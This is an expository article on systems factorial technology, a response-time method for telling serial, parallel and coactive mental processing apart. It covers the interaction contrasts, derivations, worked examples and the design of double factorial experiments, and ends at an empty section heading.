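# Systems factorial technology: inferring how processes are combined from response times

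## The question the method answers and the measures it uses

Systems factorial technology (SFT) is a set of experimental designs and response-time measures for identifying how several mental processes combine to produce a response. The psychologists James Townsend and G. Nozawa set it out in 1995. The experimenter makes separate parts of a task easier or harder, records how long people take to respond, and infers from the pattern of times whether the processes ran one after another or at the same time, and which of them had to finish before the person could respond.

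Suppose a person watches a screen on which two small lights may come on, and presses a key on seeing either. When both come on, the person may check one light and then the other, or take in both at once. They may press the key as soon as they detect one light, or wait until they have detected both, even though the instructions require only one. The key press is the same in every case, and the experimenter sees only how long it took.

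Each process under study is called a channel. The two channels here are detecting the left light and detecting the right light. The architecture is how the channels are arranged in time. In a serial architecture one channel finishes before the next begins, while in a parallel architecture all the channels start together but may finish at different times. The stopping rule is whether any one channel (OR) or every channel (AND) must finish before a response. Many papers call the OR rule "self-terminating" and the AND rule "exhaustive".

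Serial and parallel processing can each have either stopping rule, which makes four arrangements. SFT also covers a fifth, the coactive arrangement, in which parallel channels add their evidence to a common pool and the response comes when the pool reaches a single threshold. *Systems Factorial Technology Explained to Humans* (Harding, Goulet and colleagues, 2016) compares this to two workers fitting one wheel with ten lug nuts. The car moves on when all ten are tight, and if one worker is slow, the other can tighten more than half. Similarly, two faint lights could together trigger a key press before either had produced enough evidence to trigger it alone.

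Response times vary from trial to trial even when the lights stay the same, so each condition yields a distribution of times. SFT describes that distribution by its survivor function, S(t), the probability that no response has been made by time t. If a quarter of the responses have arrived by 300 milliseconds, S(300) is 0.75. The function starts at 1 and falls towards 0, and it falls later when responses are slower. It equals one minus the cumulative distribution function, which gives the probability that a response has been made by time t.

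### The two contrasts

To study the channels, the experimenter needs to change the speed of each one separately. With lights, the experimenter can do this by varying brightness. A bright light (the High level, or H, in SFT) speeds up its channel, and a dim light (the Low level, or L) slows its channel down. Two lights at two levels make four kinds of trial: HH (both bright), LH (only the left dim), HL (only the right dim), and LL (both dim).

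The mean interaction contrast (MIC) combines the mean response times (RT) from these four conditions into a single number:

MIC = RT_LL − RT_LH − RT_HL + RT_HH

The MIC is the mean response time when both lights are dim, minus the mean when only the left is dim, minus the mean when only the right is dim, plus the mean when both are bright. This equals the slowdown from dimming the left light when the right is dim (RT_LL − RT_HL) minus the slowdown from dimming it when the right is bright (RT_LH − RT_HH). If the means are 300 milliseconds for HH, 340 for LH, 350 for HL and 390 for LL, dimming the left light slows responses by 40 milliseconds in both cases, and the MIC is zero. If the LL mean were 370, dimming the left light would slow responses by only 20 milliseconds when the right was dim, and the MIC would be −20.

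The survivor interaction contrast (SIC) is the same double difference taken on the survivor functions, at every moment t:

SIC(t) = S_LL(t) − S_LH(t) − S_HL(t) + S_HH(t)

Each term is now the proportion of trials in one condition on which the person has not responded by time t. Suppose that at 350 milliseconds the person has not responded on 70 per cent of LL trials, 45 per cent of LH trials, 50 per cent of HL trials and 30 per cent of HH trials. Then SIC(350) = 0.70 − 0.45 − 0.50 + 0.30 = 0.05. Repeating the calculation for all times produces a curve.

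The MIC equals the area under the SIC curve, with stretches below zero counted as negative, because the mean of any quantity that cannot be negative equals the area under its survivor function. The SIC therefore contains all the information in the MIC and more. For example, the MIC is zero both when the SIC stays at zero and when its negative and positive parts cancel. In serial processing, the first pattern occurs under the OR rule and the second under the AND rule.

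### Donders, Sternberg and additive factors

The question is much older than these measures. Townsend (1990), in *Serial vs. Parallel Processing*, suggests that Hamilton may have been the first to try to answer it empirically. In 1859, Hamilton described tossing several dice on his desk and trying to take in the number of dots at once. The Dutch physiologist F. C. Donders introduced timing. His method of subtraction compares response times on two versions of a task, one of which includes a mental step that the other omits, and treats the difference as the duration of that step. This works only if adding the step leaves the rest of the task unchanged. Townsend considers that a strong assumption but still finds the method useful.

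In 1966 Saul Sternberg published an experiment on searching short-term memory. People held a short list of items in mind, saw a test item, and reported whether it was on the list. Response time rose in an almost straight line as the list got longer. Sternberg took this to mean that people compare the test item with the remembered ones one at a time, with each comparison adding the same amount of time. He also argued against a class of parallel models by calculating the steepest rise they could produce and showing that his data rose faster. After that paper, many psychologists took a rising straight line to mean serial processing and a flat line to mean parallel processing.

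Sternberg's second contribution, the additive factors method of 1969, leads more directly to SFT. It removes the need to insert or delete a step. For each step, the experimenter instead looks for a factor that changes only that step's duration, a condition now called selective influence. If two steps run in series and each factor affects only its own step, the delays add, so the effect of one factor is the same at every level of the other and the MIC is zero. If the effects did not add, Sternberg concluded that both factors acted on the same step.

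The method assumed serial processing from the start. Townsend points out that it could confirm seriality and selective influence together, but gave no way to interpret an interaction in terms of any other architecture. Townsend and others later provided one by proving that particular kinds of interaction follow from particular parallel arrangements. Townsend also cites doubts about the statistical power of some of the many studies that reported additive effects. Low power matters here because additivity is a finding of no interaction, and a small experiment can easily miss one.

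### Why a rising response time does not prove serial search

A parallel search can slow down as items are added because, when several channels start together and each takes a random time, the last one tends to finish later the more channels there are. Howard Egeth recognised this in 1966. It holds even with unlimited capacity, meaning that the average time for any one item stays the same however many others are in progress. But each further item adds less time than the one before, so the curve of response time against number of items should flatten, which Sternberg did not find in his data.

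His argument did not apply to parallel systems with limited capacity, in which each channel runs more slowly when there are more channels. Some of these systems match a serial search exactly. The simplest case uses exponential processing times. A process with an exponential duration has the same chance of finishing in the next instant however long it has been running, and its mean duration is 1/v, where v is its rate.

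In the serial model, a person searches n items one at a time in random order, and each item takes an independent, exponentially distributed time with rate v. The average time to finish all of them is n/v, which increases linearly with n.

In the parallel model, all n items start at once and share a fixed total rate v equally, so each runs at v/n. When one finishes, the remaining n − 1 items each run at v/(n − 1), and so on until the last item runs at v.

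When k exponential processes run side by side, the wait until the first of them finishes is also exponential, and its rate is the sum of theirs. In the parallel model with k items left, that sum is k × v/k, which is v. So the gap between one completion and the next always has rate v, exactly as in the serial model. Because the items run at equal rates, every order of finishing is equally likely, which is also true of the serial model. For any given order and any gaps t₁ to tₙ, both models give the same joint density:

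(1/n!) × v·exp(−v·t₁) × … × v·exp(−v·tₙ)

The two models predict exactly the same distributions of completion times, not just the same averages, so no amount of data from this experiment could tell them apart. If one item alone takes 100 milliseconds on average, the mean times to finish all the items are as follows.

| Model | 1 item | 2 items | 3 items | 4 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serial | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 |
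| Parallel, unlimited capacity | 100 | 150 | 183 | 208 |
| Parallel, fixed capacity shared out | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 |

A serial system can also mimic a parallel one. Zhang, Liu and Townsend (2019), in *A Theoretical Study of Process Dependence for Critical Statistics*, discuss William McGill's 1963 model of free recall, a task in which people name as many members of a category as they can, such as cities in the United States. The gaps between successive answers grow as the person goes on. In McGill's model, the person repeatedly draws one item from a search set and checks whether it belongs to the category and whether it has already come up. The time each draw takes is exponentially distributed. As recall proceeds, more draws turn up old items, so new ones arrive more slowly. With n items to find, the j-th arrives at a rate of (n − j + 1)u, where u is the rate for a single item. If n parallel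 channels start together and run independently at rate u each, the j-th item arrives at the same rate, because n − j + 1 channels are still running at that point. The serial sampler therefore produces the same distribution of times as a parallel system of unlimited capacity. Rohrer and Wixted found in 1994 that gaps in recall grew much as this formula predicts, but because both systems predict the same gaps, the good fit was not evidence for one over the other.

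Townsend had been working on such equivalences since 1969. In 1971, his *A note on the identifiably of parallel and serial processes* gave general definitions of parallel and serial systems, summarised how well experimenters could distinguish exponential versions of them, and suggested stronger tests. Townsend in 1976 and Dirk Vorberg in 1977 followed with theorems covering much wider classes of model.

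A rising straight line therefore shows primarily that capacity is limited, which can happen with serial processing, limited-capacity parallel processing, or a hybrid of the two. A flat line is more informative, since under certain conditions it is strong evidence for parallel processing. By 1990 Townsend was complaining that researchers had gone back to automatically taking rising lines as evidence of serial processing. Some defended this as the simpler explanation, but he was not persuaded. With practice, some searches that begin with a steep line come close to a flat one, and it is arguably simpler to suppose that a parallel system gained capacity than that a serial system became parallel. He also worried about calling processing serial merely by convention, because later readers tend to mistake an uncontested convention for a fact.

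### Varying speed instead of number

Adding items to a search changes both the number of processes and the demand on any capacity they share, so the straight-line increase in response time cannot be used to separate the two effects. SFT keeps the number of processes fixed by leaving both lights on in all four conditions and changing only their brightness. Harding and colleagues compare the experimenter to someone outside a car plant who can see only a chassis go in and a finished car come out, and who wants to know how two workers, Alice and Bob, divide the job of fitting the front wheels. The observer might find out by keeping Alice awake all night, then Bob, then both, and timing the cars on each occasion rather than just counting them. Both wheels must go on, so if the two work in turn, their delays add. If they work side by side, their delays overlap when both are tired, and the total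 delay is less than the sum of the two.

Additive factors experiments already varied speed in this way. The 1995 work extended the comparison from mean response times to whole survivor functions, and Zhang and colleagues note that this made much more precise diagnoses possible. They also note that the method is limited in practice because every factor must have a faster and a slower level, which some features lack. For example, people may process red and green equally fast.

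The method's inferences now depend on selective influence, and a parallel model with shared capacity can look serial by violating it. Suppose the task requires both lights, and each light adds a certain amount of work for a common supply of capacity that is always fully in use. The total time is then the sum of the times needed for the two amounts of work, whether the person does them in turn or at once. Dimming each light adds its own delay, so the MIC is zero and the SIC is identical to that of a serial system with the AND rule. The model violates selective influence because the left channel's capacity goes to the right channel when the left one finishes, so the brightness of the left light affects when the right channel finishes. Under the OR rule, the test can distinguish this model from a serial one because the response comes before any capacity is reallocated.

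## What each processing arrangement predicts

Each of the five arrangements produces a different SIC shape, which can be derived in a few lines of algebra. Townsend and Nozawa (1995) derived the original predictions in *Spatio-temporal properties of elementary perception*, and others have since found more general proofs.

X is the time the left channel takes, and Y is the time the right channel takes. S_XL(t) is the probability that the left channel is still running at time t when its light is dim, and S_XH(t) is the same probability when its light is bright. S_YL(t) and S_YH(t) are the corresponding probabilities for the right channel. In S_LH(t) and the other observed survivor functions, the first subscript is still the left light's level.

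### Three assumptions

The first assumption is selective influence, which makes S_XL(t) the same function whether the right light is bright or dim. Without this assumption, the terms in the SIC could not cancel.

The second is that the two channels are independent, so a slow left channel on one trial does not help predict the right channel's time. Zhang, Liu and Townsend (2017) explain in *A Theoretical Study of Process Dependence for Standard Two-Process Serial Models* that a channel's processing time is defined differently in the two architectures. In a serial model, it is the gap between one completion and the next. In a parallel model, it runs from the common start until that channel finishes. If the left channel finishes at 200 milliseconds and the right at 230, the right channel's time is 30 milliseconds in a serial system and 230 in a parallel one.

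The third assumption is stochastic dominance, meaning that S_XL(t) is at least as large as S_XH(t) at every t, and likewise for Y. A difference in means would not be enough, because a dim light might slow detection on average but also make it more variable, so that a few of the dim trials were among the fastest. The survivor functions would then cross, and the proofs below would fail.

None of this requires the distributions to have a particular form. They may be skewed, have two peaks or fit no standard formula. Gondan describes selective influence and stochastic ordering as "fairly weak assumptions" in *Interaction contrasts for choice responses*.

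The derivations are easier to follow with a symbol for the effect of dimming one light:

D_X(t) = S_XL(t) − S_XH(t)

D_Y(t) = S_YL(t) − S_YH(t)

D_X(t) is how much dimming the left channel's light raises the probability that the channel is still running at time t. It starts at zero, since no channel has finished at time zero under either brightness, and returns to zero once the channel has almost certainly finished under both. Stochastic dominance means it is never negative.

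The area under the SIC gives the MIC for every arrangement, because a response that arrives at time T is outstanding from 0 to T and so adds T to the area under the survivor function. Averaging over trials and combining the four conditions with their signs gives, with the integral running from zero to infinity:

∫ SIC(t) dt = RT_LL − RT_LH − RT_HL + RT_HH = MIC

### Parallel channels

Under the OR rule, a person who processes both lights at once responds when the faster channel finishes. No response has occurred by time t only if both channels are still running. Because the channels are independent, the probability of that is the product of the two separate probabilities. In the LH condition, for example, S_LH(t) = S_XL(t)·S_YH(t). Putting all four products into the SIC gives:

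SIC(t) = S_XL·S_YL − S_XL·S_YH − S_XH·S_YL + S_XH·S_YH

This factorises:

SIC(t) = (S_XL − S_XH)(S_YL − S_YH) = D_X(t)·D_Y(t)

Neither factor is ever negative, so the SIC is never negative, and the MIC is positive as long as the two effects overlap at some point in time. Dimming the left light slows responses more when the right light is also dim, because when the right light is bright, its channel usually finishes first and triggers the response, so the left channel's speed makes little difference.

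Under the AND rule, the person responds when the slower channel finishes, and a response has occurred by time t only if both channels have finished. The probability that the left channel has finished is 1 − S_XL(t) when its light is dim, and so on for the other cases. The survivor function is therefore one minus a product of such terms:

S_LH(t) = 1 − (1 − S_XL(t))(1 − S_YH(t))

The ones cancel in the SIC, because two of the four conditions enter with a plus and two with a minus. What remains is:

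SIC(t) = −D_X(t)·D_Y(t)

The SIC is never positive, the reverse of the OR case, and the MIC is negative. A dim right light often delays the response by itself, so dimming the left light too adds less delay than it would if the right light were bright.

### Serial channels

Both lights are on in all four conditions, so a person who checks them one at a time under the OR rule can respond after the first. Suppose they check the left light first with probability p. On those trials the response time is X, and on the rest it is Y. In the LH condition the survivor function is:

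S_LH(t) = p·S_XL(t) + (1 − p)·S_YH(t)

Each condition's survivor function is the sum of one term that depends only on the left light and one that depends only on the right. The double difference cancels both terms, so the SIC is zero at every t and the MIC is also zero. The terms cancel only if p is the same in all four conditions, which would not be the case if people tended to check the brighter light first.

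Serial processing with the AND rule takes more work. The response time is X + Y, and the order of checking makes no difference. At time t the person has not responded if the left channel alone has taken longer than t, or if it finished at some earlier moment x and the right channel has then taken longer than the remaining t − x. With f_XL for the probability density of X when the left light is dim, the LH condition has:

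S_LH(t) = S_XL(t) + ∫ f_XL(x)·S_YH(t − x) dx

The integral runs from 0 to t. The first term does not depend on the right light, so it cancels when the four conditions are combined. The rest factorises inside the integral:

SIC(t) = ∫ [f_XL(x) − f_XH(x)]·D_Y(t − x) dx

Early on, the bright light produces more completions than the dim one, so the term in square brackets is negative and the SIC starts below zero. The term becomes positive later, when the delayed completions occur.

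A further step gives the exact relation between the two parts. The density of X is minus the slope of its survivor function, so the bracket equals minus the slope of D_X. It follows that the SIC is minus the slope of another function:

SIC(t) = −G′(t), where G(t) = ∫ D_X(x)·D_Y(t − x) dx

G combines the two dimming effects. It starts at zero, is never negative, and returns to zero. The SIC is negative while G rises and positive while G falls. The area under the SIC up to any time t is −G(t), so the negative area up to that time is always at least as large as the positive area. Because G returns to zero, the two areas are equal overall and the MIC is zero.

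If G has several peaks, the SIC can cross zero several times. The number of crossings must be odd, because the curve starts negative and finishes positive. Yang, Fifić and Townsend (2014), in *Survivor interaction contrast wiggle predictions*, showed this for two serial channels with the AND rule, and also that the curve crosses zero exactly once under strict log-concavity. A positive function is strictly log-concave if its logarithm always bends downwards, which rules out a second peak. Given the formula for G, if D_X and D_Y are both log-concave then G is too, so it rises once and falls once. Without some such condition, a serial AND curve can cross zero three times.

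### When the channels vary together

Independence is the least plausible of the three assumptions, because a person who is drowsy on one trial will probably be slow to detect both lights. Zhang and Dzhafarov (2015), in *Noncontextuality with Marginal Selectivity in Reconstructing Mental Architectures*, prove the parallel and serial AND results without it. They allow both channels to depend on a common source of randomness, provided that the factors do not change that source and each factor affects only its own channel. Earlier work by Dzhafarov, Schweickert and Sung also allowed a common source but needed additional assumptions about the densities for more complex arrangements.

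Their method holds everything random about a trial fixed, so each channel's time depends only on its own light. Suppose that on some trial the left channel would take 200 milliseconds with a bright light and 260 with a dim one, and the right channel would take 230 or 330. We can then calculate the response time in each of the four conditions. A fixed time has a survivor function that is 1 until the response and 0 afterwards, so the SIC for this one trial can only be −1, 0 or +1.

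| Arrangement | HH | LH | HL | LL | SIC for this trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel OR | 200 | 230 | 200 | 260 | +1 from 230 to 260 ms, otherwise 0 |
| Parallel AND | 230 | 260 | 330 | 330 | −1 from 230 to 260 ms, otherwise 0 |
| Serial OR, left first | 200 | 260 | 200 | 260 | 0 throughout |
| Serial AND | 430 | 490 | 530 | 590 | −1 from 430 to 490 ms, +1 from 530 to 590 ms, otherwise 0 |

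The SIC can equal −1 only after the HH response has occurred and before either mixed condition has produced a response. It can equal +1 only after both mixed responses have occurred and before the LL response. Under the parallel OR rule, the channel that is faster when both lights are bright sets the response time, so dimming the other light does not change it. One of the mixed conditions therefore always ties with HH, and the SIC is never negative. Under the parallel AND rule, one of the mixed conditions always ties with LL, so the SIC is never positive.

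In the serial AND case, dimming the left light adds 60 milliseconds to the response time and dimming the right adds 100, whether the other light is bright or dim. The negative stretch runs from the HH response to the first mixed response, and the positive stretch runs from the second mixed response to the LL response. Both last 60 milliseconds, the smaller of the two delays.

The SIC for the whole experiment is the average of these single-trial curves over every value of the common source. If none of them goes below zero, neither does the average, and if each has equal positive and negative areas, the average does too. Drowsiness that slows both channels therefore doesn't change the signs or the balance of areas, although the product D_X(t)·D_Y(t) no longer gives the exact height of the parallel curves. The ordering assumption also becomes stricter, because dimming must slow a channel or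 leave its speed unchanged at every level of the common source. Zhang and Dzhafarov define their contrast on cumulative distribution functions, so the signs in their theorems are the reverse of those here.

The theorems also cover channels that are part of a larger network. A measured response time includes stages that belong to neither channel, such as moving the finger to press the key. If such a stage adds the same time in all four conditions of a fixed trial, it moves that trial's whole curve to the right and changes nothing else. Averaging over trials smears the observed SIC, but a parallel OR curve remains non-negative, a parallel AND curve remains non-positive, and the area under any of the curves is unchanged. A third process that runs alongside a serial pair, however, can change the MIC. If a person waits for both channels in turn but guesses after a deadline, the MIC can become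 negative even though the channels are serial.

### A worked example

Suppose that each channel takes an exponentially distributed time, with a rate of 2 per second when its light is dim and 4 per second when it is bright. The means are 500 and 250 milliseconds. With t in seconds, the survivor functions are e^(−2t) and e^(−4t), so both channels have the same dimming effect:

D(t) = e^(−2t) − e^(−4t)

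The parallel OR curve is D squared. At 250 milliseconds, D is 0.607 − 0.368 = 0.239, so the SIC is +0.057. The curve peaks at 0.0625 at about 350 milliseconds. The parallel AND curve has the same values with a minus sign.

For the serial AND model, the two exponential times have to be added. The survivor function of the sum is (1 + 2t)e^(−2t) when both lights are dim, (1 + 4t)e^(−4t) when both are bright, and 2e^(−2t) − e^(−4t) when one is dim and one is bright. Combining them gives:

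SIC(t) = (2t − 3)e^(−2t) + (4t + 3)e^(−4t)

The curve is at −0.045 at 250 milliseconds and crosses zero once, at about 1,075 milliseconds. The areas before and after the crossing are both about 37 milliseconds. Log-concavity predicts a single crossing, and D(t) is log-concave because log D(t) = −2t + log(1 − e^(−2t)) bends downwards everywhere.

The table gives calculated mean response times in milliseconds. When two exponential processes race, the mean time until the first finishes is one divided by the sum of their rates. The mean time until both finish is the sum of their separate means minus the mean time until the first finishes. The serial OR values are for a person who is equally likely to check either light first. The LH and HL means are the same because the two channels are alike.

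| Arrangement | HH | LH and HL | LL | MIC | SIC at 250 ms | SIC at 500 ms | SIC at 1,500 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel OR | 125 | 166.7 | 250 | +41.7 | +0.057 | +0.054 | +0.002 |
| Parallel AND | 375 | 583.3 | 750 | −41.7 | −0.057 | −0.054 | −0.002 |
| Serial OR | 250 | 375 | 500 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Serial AND | 500 | 750 | 1,000 | 0 | −0.045 | −0.059 | +0.022 |

The effects are small even though dimming a light doubles its channel's average time. An SIC of 0.057 is a difference of less than six percentage points, and estimating it requires four separate sets of trials. At 250 milliseconds, the parallel AND and serial AND curves are also close, at −0.057 and −0.045. The positive part of the serial curve, which appears more than a second into the trial, distinguishes them.

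### The coactive arrangement

A coactive system has no separate finishing time for each channel, so the proofs above do not cover it, and its predictions must be derived from a model of how evidence builds up. The usual choice is a Poisson process, in which units of evidence, called counts, arrive at random moments with a constant average rate. Each light produces its own stream of counts, both streams feed one pool, and the person responds when the pool reaches K counts.

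Two independent Poisson streams with rates a and b combine into a single Poisson stream with rate a + b. The pooled stream can therefore be treated as one channel whose rate, written v, is the sum of the two lights' rates. No response has occurred by time t if fewer than K counts have arrived. For a threshold of three, the probability of that is:

S(t) = e^(−vt)·(1 + vt + (vt)²/2)

With the same rates as before, 2 per second for a dim light and 4 for a bright one, v is 4 in the LL condition, 6 in the two mixed conditions and 8 in the HH condition. At 250 milliseconds the survivor functions are 0.920 for LL, 0.809 for each mixed condition and 0.677 for HH, so the SIC is −0.021. At 500 milliseconds it is +0.068. The curve falls to a minimum of about −0.023 a little after 200 milliseconds, crosses zero at about 340 milliseconds, and rises to a peak of 0.14 after 800 milliseconds.

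The early dip occurs because three counts rarely arrive in a very short time, and the chance that they do grows faster than the pooled rate, v. Soon after the start, the probability of a response is approximately (vt)³/6. Going from no bright lights to one raises v³ from 64 to 216, a gain of 152, while going from one to two raises it from 216 to 512, a gain of 296. The HH condition therefore has more early responses than it would if the effects of brightening each light added, which pushes the SIC below zero.

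The MIC is still positive. The mean wait for K counts at rate v is K/v, so for three counts the means are 750 milliseconds for LL, 500 for each mixed condition and 375 for HH. The MIC is 750 − 500 − 500 + 375 = +125 milliseconds. In this example the area below zero is about 4 milliseconds, compared with about 129 above it.

With a threshold of one count, the response comes as soon as either light produces its first count. The wait for the first count in a Poisson stream is exponential, so this is the parallel OR race of the worked example, with the same SIC and an MIC of +41.7 milliseconds. The SIC therefore has no dip, and one cannot tell from response times whether the evidence was pooled. The dip becomes more prominent at higher thresholds. As the threshold K grows, the waiting times become less variable relative to their length, and with these rates the SIC's negative area approaches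 half its positive area. The negative area always remains smaller than the positive area because the MIC is positive for every K.

Houpt and Townsend (2011), in *An Extension of SIC Predictions to the Wiener Coactive Model*, describe the Poisson curve as having a "down–up–down" form, with an early negative region smaller than the later positive one, and find the same form when evidence builds up continuously instead of in counts. The coactive prediction still depends more on the details of the model than the other four do. For example, the calculation above assumes that both streams start together, but the coactive model in *Redundancy Gains in Absolute Judgments of Loudness and Brightness* pools evidence from a sound and a light and allows one sense to start later than the other. Until the second sense starts, the pool grows only at the first one's rate.

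### The five predictions compared

The MIC alone sorts the five arrangements into three groups. It is positive for parallel OR and coactive processing, and zero for the two serial models. The SIC can separate the members of each group, but two of the distinctions are subtle. The coactive curve differs from the parallel OR curve in having an early negative dip, which may be very small. Coactive and serial AND curves both start negative and then turn positive, so telling them apart depends on whether the negative and positive areas are equal. The table below follows Houpt and colleagues (2012) in classifying the models by whether the SIC has a positive part, whether it has a negative part, and what the MIC is.

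| Arrangement | Positive part | Negative part | Shape of the SIC | MIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel OR | Yes | No | Zero or above throughout | Positive |
| Parallel AND | No | Yes | Zero or below throughout | Negative |
| Serial OR | No | No | Zero throughout | Zero |
| Serial AND | Yes | Yes | Negative first, positive last, with equal areas | Zero |
| Coactive, threshold above one count | Yes | Yes | Smaller negative part, then larger positive part | Positive |

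## Designing the double factorial experiment

The five predictions concern trials on which both lights are on. If both lights were on in every trial, people could press the key without looking, and the experimenter could not tell whether a second light changes how fast people detect the first. The double factorial design therefore also includes trials with one light or none. It varies both whether each light appears and how bright it is. Each light can be absent, dim or bright, so there are nine types of trial.

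The last two columns of the table show each type's share of trials when each light appears on half of all trials and when each appears on two-thirds. In both cases, the lights appear independently of each other, and bright and dim are equally common.

| Trial type | Left light | Right light | Measures that use it | Share (half) | Share (two-thirds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH | Bright | Bright | SIC, capacity | 1/16 | 1/9 |
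| HL | Bright | Dim | SIC, capacity | 1/16 | 1/9 |
| LH | Dim | Bright | SIC, capacity | 1/16 | 1/9 |
| LL | Dim | Dim | SIC, capacity | 1/16 | 1/9 |
| Left only, High | Bright | Absent | Capacity | 1/8 | 1/9 |
| Left only, Low | Dim | Absent | Capacity | 1/8 | 1/9 |
| Right only, High | Absent | Bright | Capacity | 1/8 | 1/9 |
| Right only, Low | Absent | Dim | Capacity | 1/8 | 1/9 |
| No light | Absent | Absent | Neither; reveals guessing | 1/4 | 1/9 |

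Workload capacity is how processing speed changes when more channels are active, so measuring it requires response times for each light alone and for both together. Fox and Houpt (2016), in *The perceptual processing of fused multi-spectral imagery*, used this comparison to study displays that combine an infrared image with a visible-light one. Many earlier studies had compared a combined image with a single one, so any benefit could have come from either the way the images were combined or the extra information. Fox and Houpt instead used each participant's single-image trials to predict how fast that person would respond to both images if processing one image did not affect processing the other. They then compared the prediction with the actual times.

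### The dot-detection study of 1995

In their 1995 study, Nozawa and Townsend applied the design to the detection of dots. According to Fifić and Little (2017), in *Stretching Mental Processes*, a dot appeared on the left, on the right, on both sides or not at all, and the observer pressed a button on detecting any dot. Psychologists already used such tasks, called redundant target tasks because either of two targets is enough for the response. The existing design varied only the number and position of the dots. Nozawa and Townsend also varied the brightness of each dot between High and Low, which produced the nine trial types.

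People typically detect two dots faster than one. This may be because the channels race, since the faster of two variable times is on average shorter than either time alone. With the exponential channels of the worked example, detection takes 250 milliseconds on average with one bright light and 125 with two, although neither channel has sped up. Alternatively, the channels may pool their evidence, as in the coactive arrangement. Both explanations predict faster responses to two dots, so we can't tell them apart from a faster average alone. If the experimenter varies the brightness of both dots, they can calculate an SIC, and an early dip in it would favour pooling over a race.

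### Choosing the property and its levels

A factor has to change how long its channel takes. Fifić and Little distinguish two ways to do this. In external stretching, the experimenter changes the strength or clarity of the stimulus itself, for example by dimming, blurring, shrinking or masking it. Eidels and colleagues did this in a version of the Stroop task in which people looked for red in either a word's meaning or its colour. They varied the legibility of the font for the meaning channel and the saturation for the colour channel.

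Internal stretching changes how a stimulus relates to others in the task. Townsend and Fifić used it in 2004 to study memory search. People memorised two short nonsense words and then saw a test word. Some words used the consonants L, M and N, and the others used F, S and V. If the test word is VAS, people should take longer to reject FAV as a match than LAM, because FAV sounds more like VAS. Fifić, Little and Nosofsky applied a similar method to drawings of lamps, which people sorted into two categories by the width of the base and the curve of the top. A lamp closer to the category boundary on one feature takes longer to judge on that feature.

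Internal stretching can affect processes that brightness cannot, but it is riskier because it depends on a boundary that each participant, rather than the experimenter, sets. If a participant's boundary is slanted, so that a wider base changes how much curve they require, the width of the base also affects their judgement of the top, which violates selective influence. Brightness does not depend on such a boundary, so it is the safer choice when the task allows it.

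The gap between High and Low needs to be large, because for independent parallel channels the height of the SIC is the product of the salience effects on the two channels. In the worked example, the parallel OR curve peaks at 0.0625. If the dim lights were brighter, so that each channel averaged 333 milliseconds for a dim light instead of 500, the peak would be 0.011. Measuring that peak with the same relative precision would take about thirty times as many trials.

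If the gap between levels is too large, people miss very dim lights and may change how they do the task, for instance by checking the brighter light first. People also differ in sensitivity, so levels that suit one person may be too close together for another. A short pilot session lets the experimenter set the levels for each person.

Fifić and Little suggest adding a medium level where possible. Three levels of each light give nine conditions with both lights on. The experimenter can choose two levels of each light in nine ways and calculate an SIC for each choice. If the architecture stays the same, all nine curves should have the same type of shape. The curves share data, so they are not nine independent confirmations. Different shapes would suggest that people process faint and strong stimuli differently or that something else in the experiment is uncontrolled.

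### Choosing a task that requires OR or AND

When people must press a key if they see any light, all five arrangements remain possible, and the experiment can reveal the stopping rule. If they must press only when both lights are on, anyone who stops after detecting one will make mistakes on single-light trials. High accuracy on those trials is therefore evidence against an OR rule, which leaves parallel AND, serial AND and coactive processing.

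Memory search requires an AND rule when the test word is not on the list, because the person has to reject every item. Townsend and Fifić therefore calculated their contrast from those trials. In the lamp task, either feature can be enough to place a lamp in one category, while the other category requires both.

Requiring AND removes one unknown but has two drawbacks. A parallel system with shared capacity can then look exactly like a serial one, which cannot happen under OR. In the light task, requiring AND also turns single-light trials into "no" trials, so their response times are no longer a comparable baseline for measuring capacity.

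The four conditions in the contrast should all call for the same response, whichever rule the task requires. Fifić and Little warn that combining trials from both sides of a category boundary may mix two stopping rules in one calculation. A curve calculated from such a mixture would not describe either rule.

### Balancing the trial types

In both versions of the design in the table, the right light is equally likely to appear whether or not the left one does. An experimenter who wanted more data for the SIC might instead show both lights on half of the trials, each light alone on an eighth, and no light on a quarter. The right light would then appear on 80 per cent of trials with the left light and 33 per cent of trials without it.

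People can learn such a pattern without being told. If they have not yet noticed a dim left light, they have reason to doubt that the right light is on, and may want more evidence before accepting that it is. The brightness of the left light would then affect the speed of the right channel. Brightness needs the same balance, so that a bright left light does not make a bright right light more likely.

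In the balanced version where each light appears on half of the trials, only a quarter of all trials contribute to the SIC, but another quarter have no light, which discourages guessing. In the other balanced version, where each light appears on two-thirds of the trials, 44 per cent contribute, but a person who pressed the key on every trial would be right 89 per cent of the time. The second version is more efficient if people are careful, which the experimenter can check from their responses on the no-light trials.

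The experimenter should also mix the trial types in random order. If all the LL trials came in one block, people would know what to expect and might search differently than in the HH block.

### How many trials, and how accurate

Each point on the SIC combines four estimated proportions, each with its own sampling error. With 100 trials in each of the four conditions, the standard error at the peak of the worked parallel OR curve is about 0.068, slightly more than the height of the peak. With 400 trials per condition, it falls to 0.034. The number of trials needed depends on the statistical test, but a few dozen per condition are unlikely to be enough.

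Getting 400 trials in each condition takes 6,400 trials if each light appears half the time, or 3,600 if each appears two-thirds of the time. At four seconds a trial, even 3,600 trials take four hours, so the experimenter has to spread them over several sessions. People may speed up across sessions, as Fox and Houpt's participants did, becoming faster and more accurate over several days of practice. Including every trial type in every session keeps practice from affecting some conditions more than others.

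The number of conditions also grows quickly with the number of processes. In *Double jeopardy in inferring cognitive processes*, Fific (2014) argues that studying n processes requires n separate factors and all 2ⁿ combinations of their levels. That means four conditions for two processes and 64 for six. Adding trials on which some items are absent raises the total to 3ⁿ, or 729 for six. Experimenters can omit or merge combinations to save effort, but they may then lose the interactions that distinguish one architecture from another.

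Accuracy matters because the predictions describe when the necessary channels finish, and a wrong response may occur before that. Analysing only the correct trials does not solve the problem, because errors are usually more common in some conditions than in others. Suppose people must press only when both lights are on, and one person processes the lights in parallel at the speeds of the worked example but gives up and answers "no" after one second. That person is wrong on 25 per cent of LL trials, 15 per cent of trials with one dim light and 4 per cent of HH trials. The lost trials are the slowest, and the LL condition loses the most. The MIC calculated from the rest is about −16 milliseconds instead of −42, which is closer to the serial value of zero.

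Fifić and Little therefore recommend levels that allow nearly error-free performance, but accept a moderate number of errors. Little, Yang, Eidels and Townsend later extended SFT to wrong responses in a 2022 paper listed in Indiana University's *all publications*.

### Why to analyse each person separately

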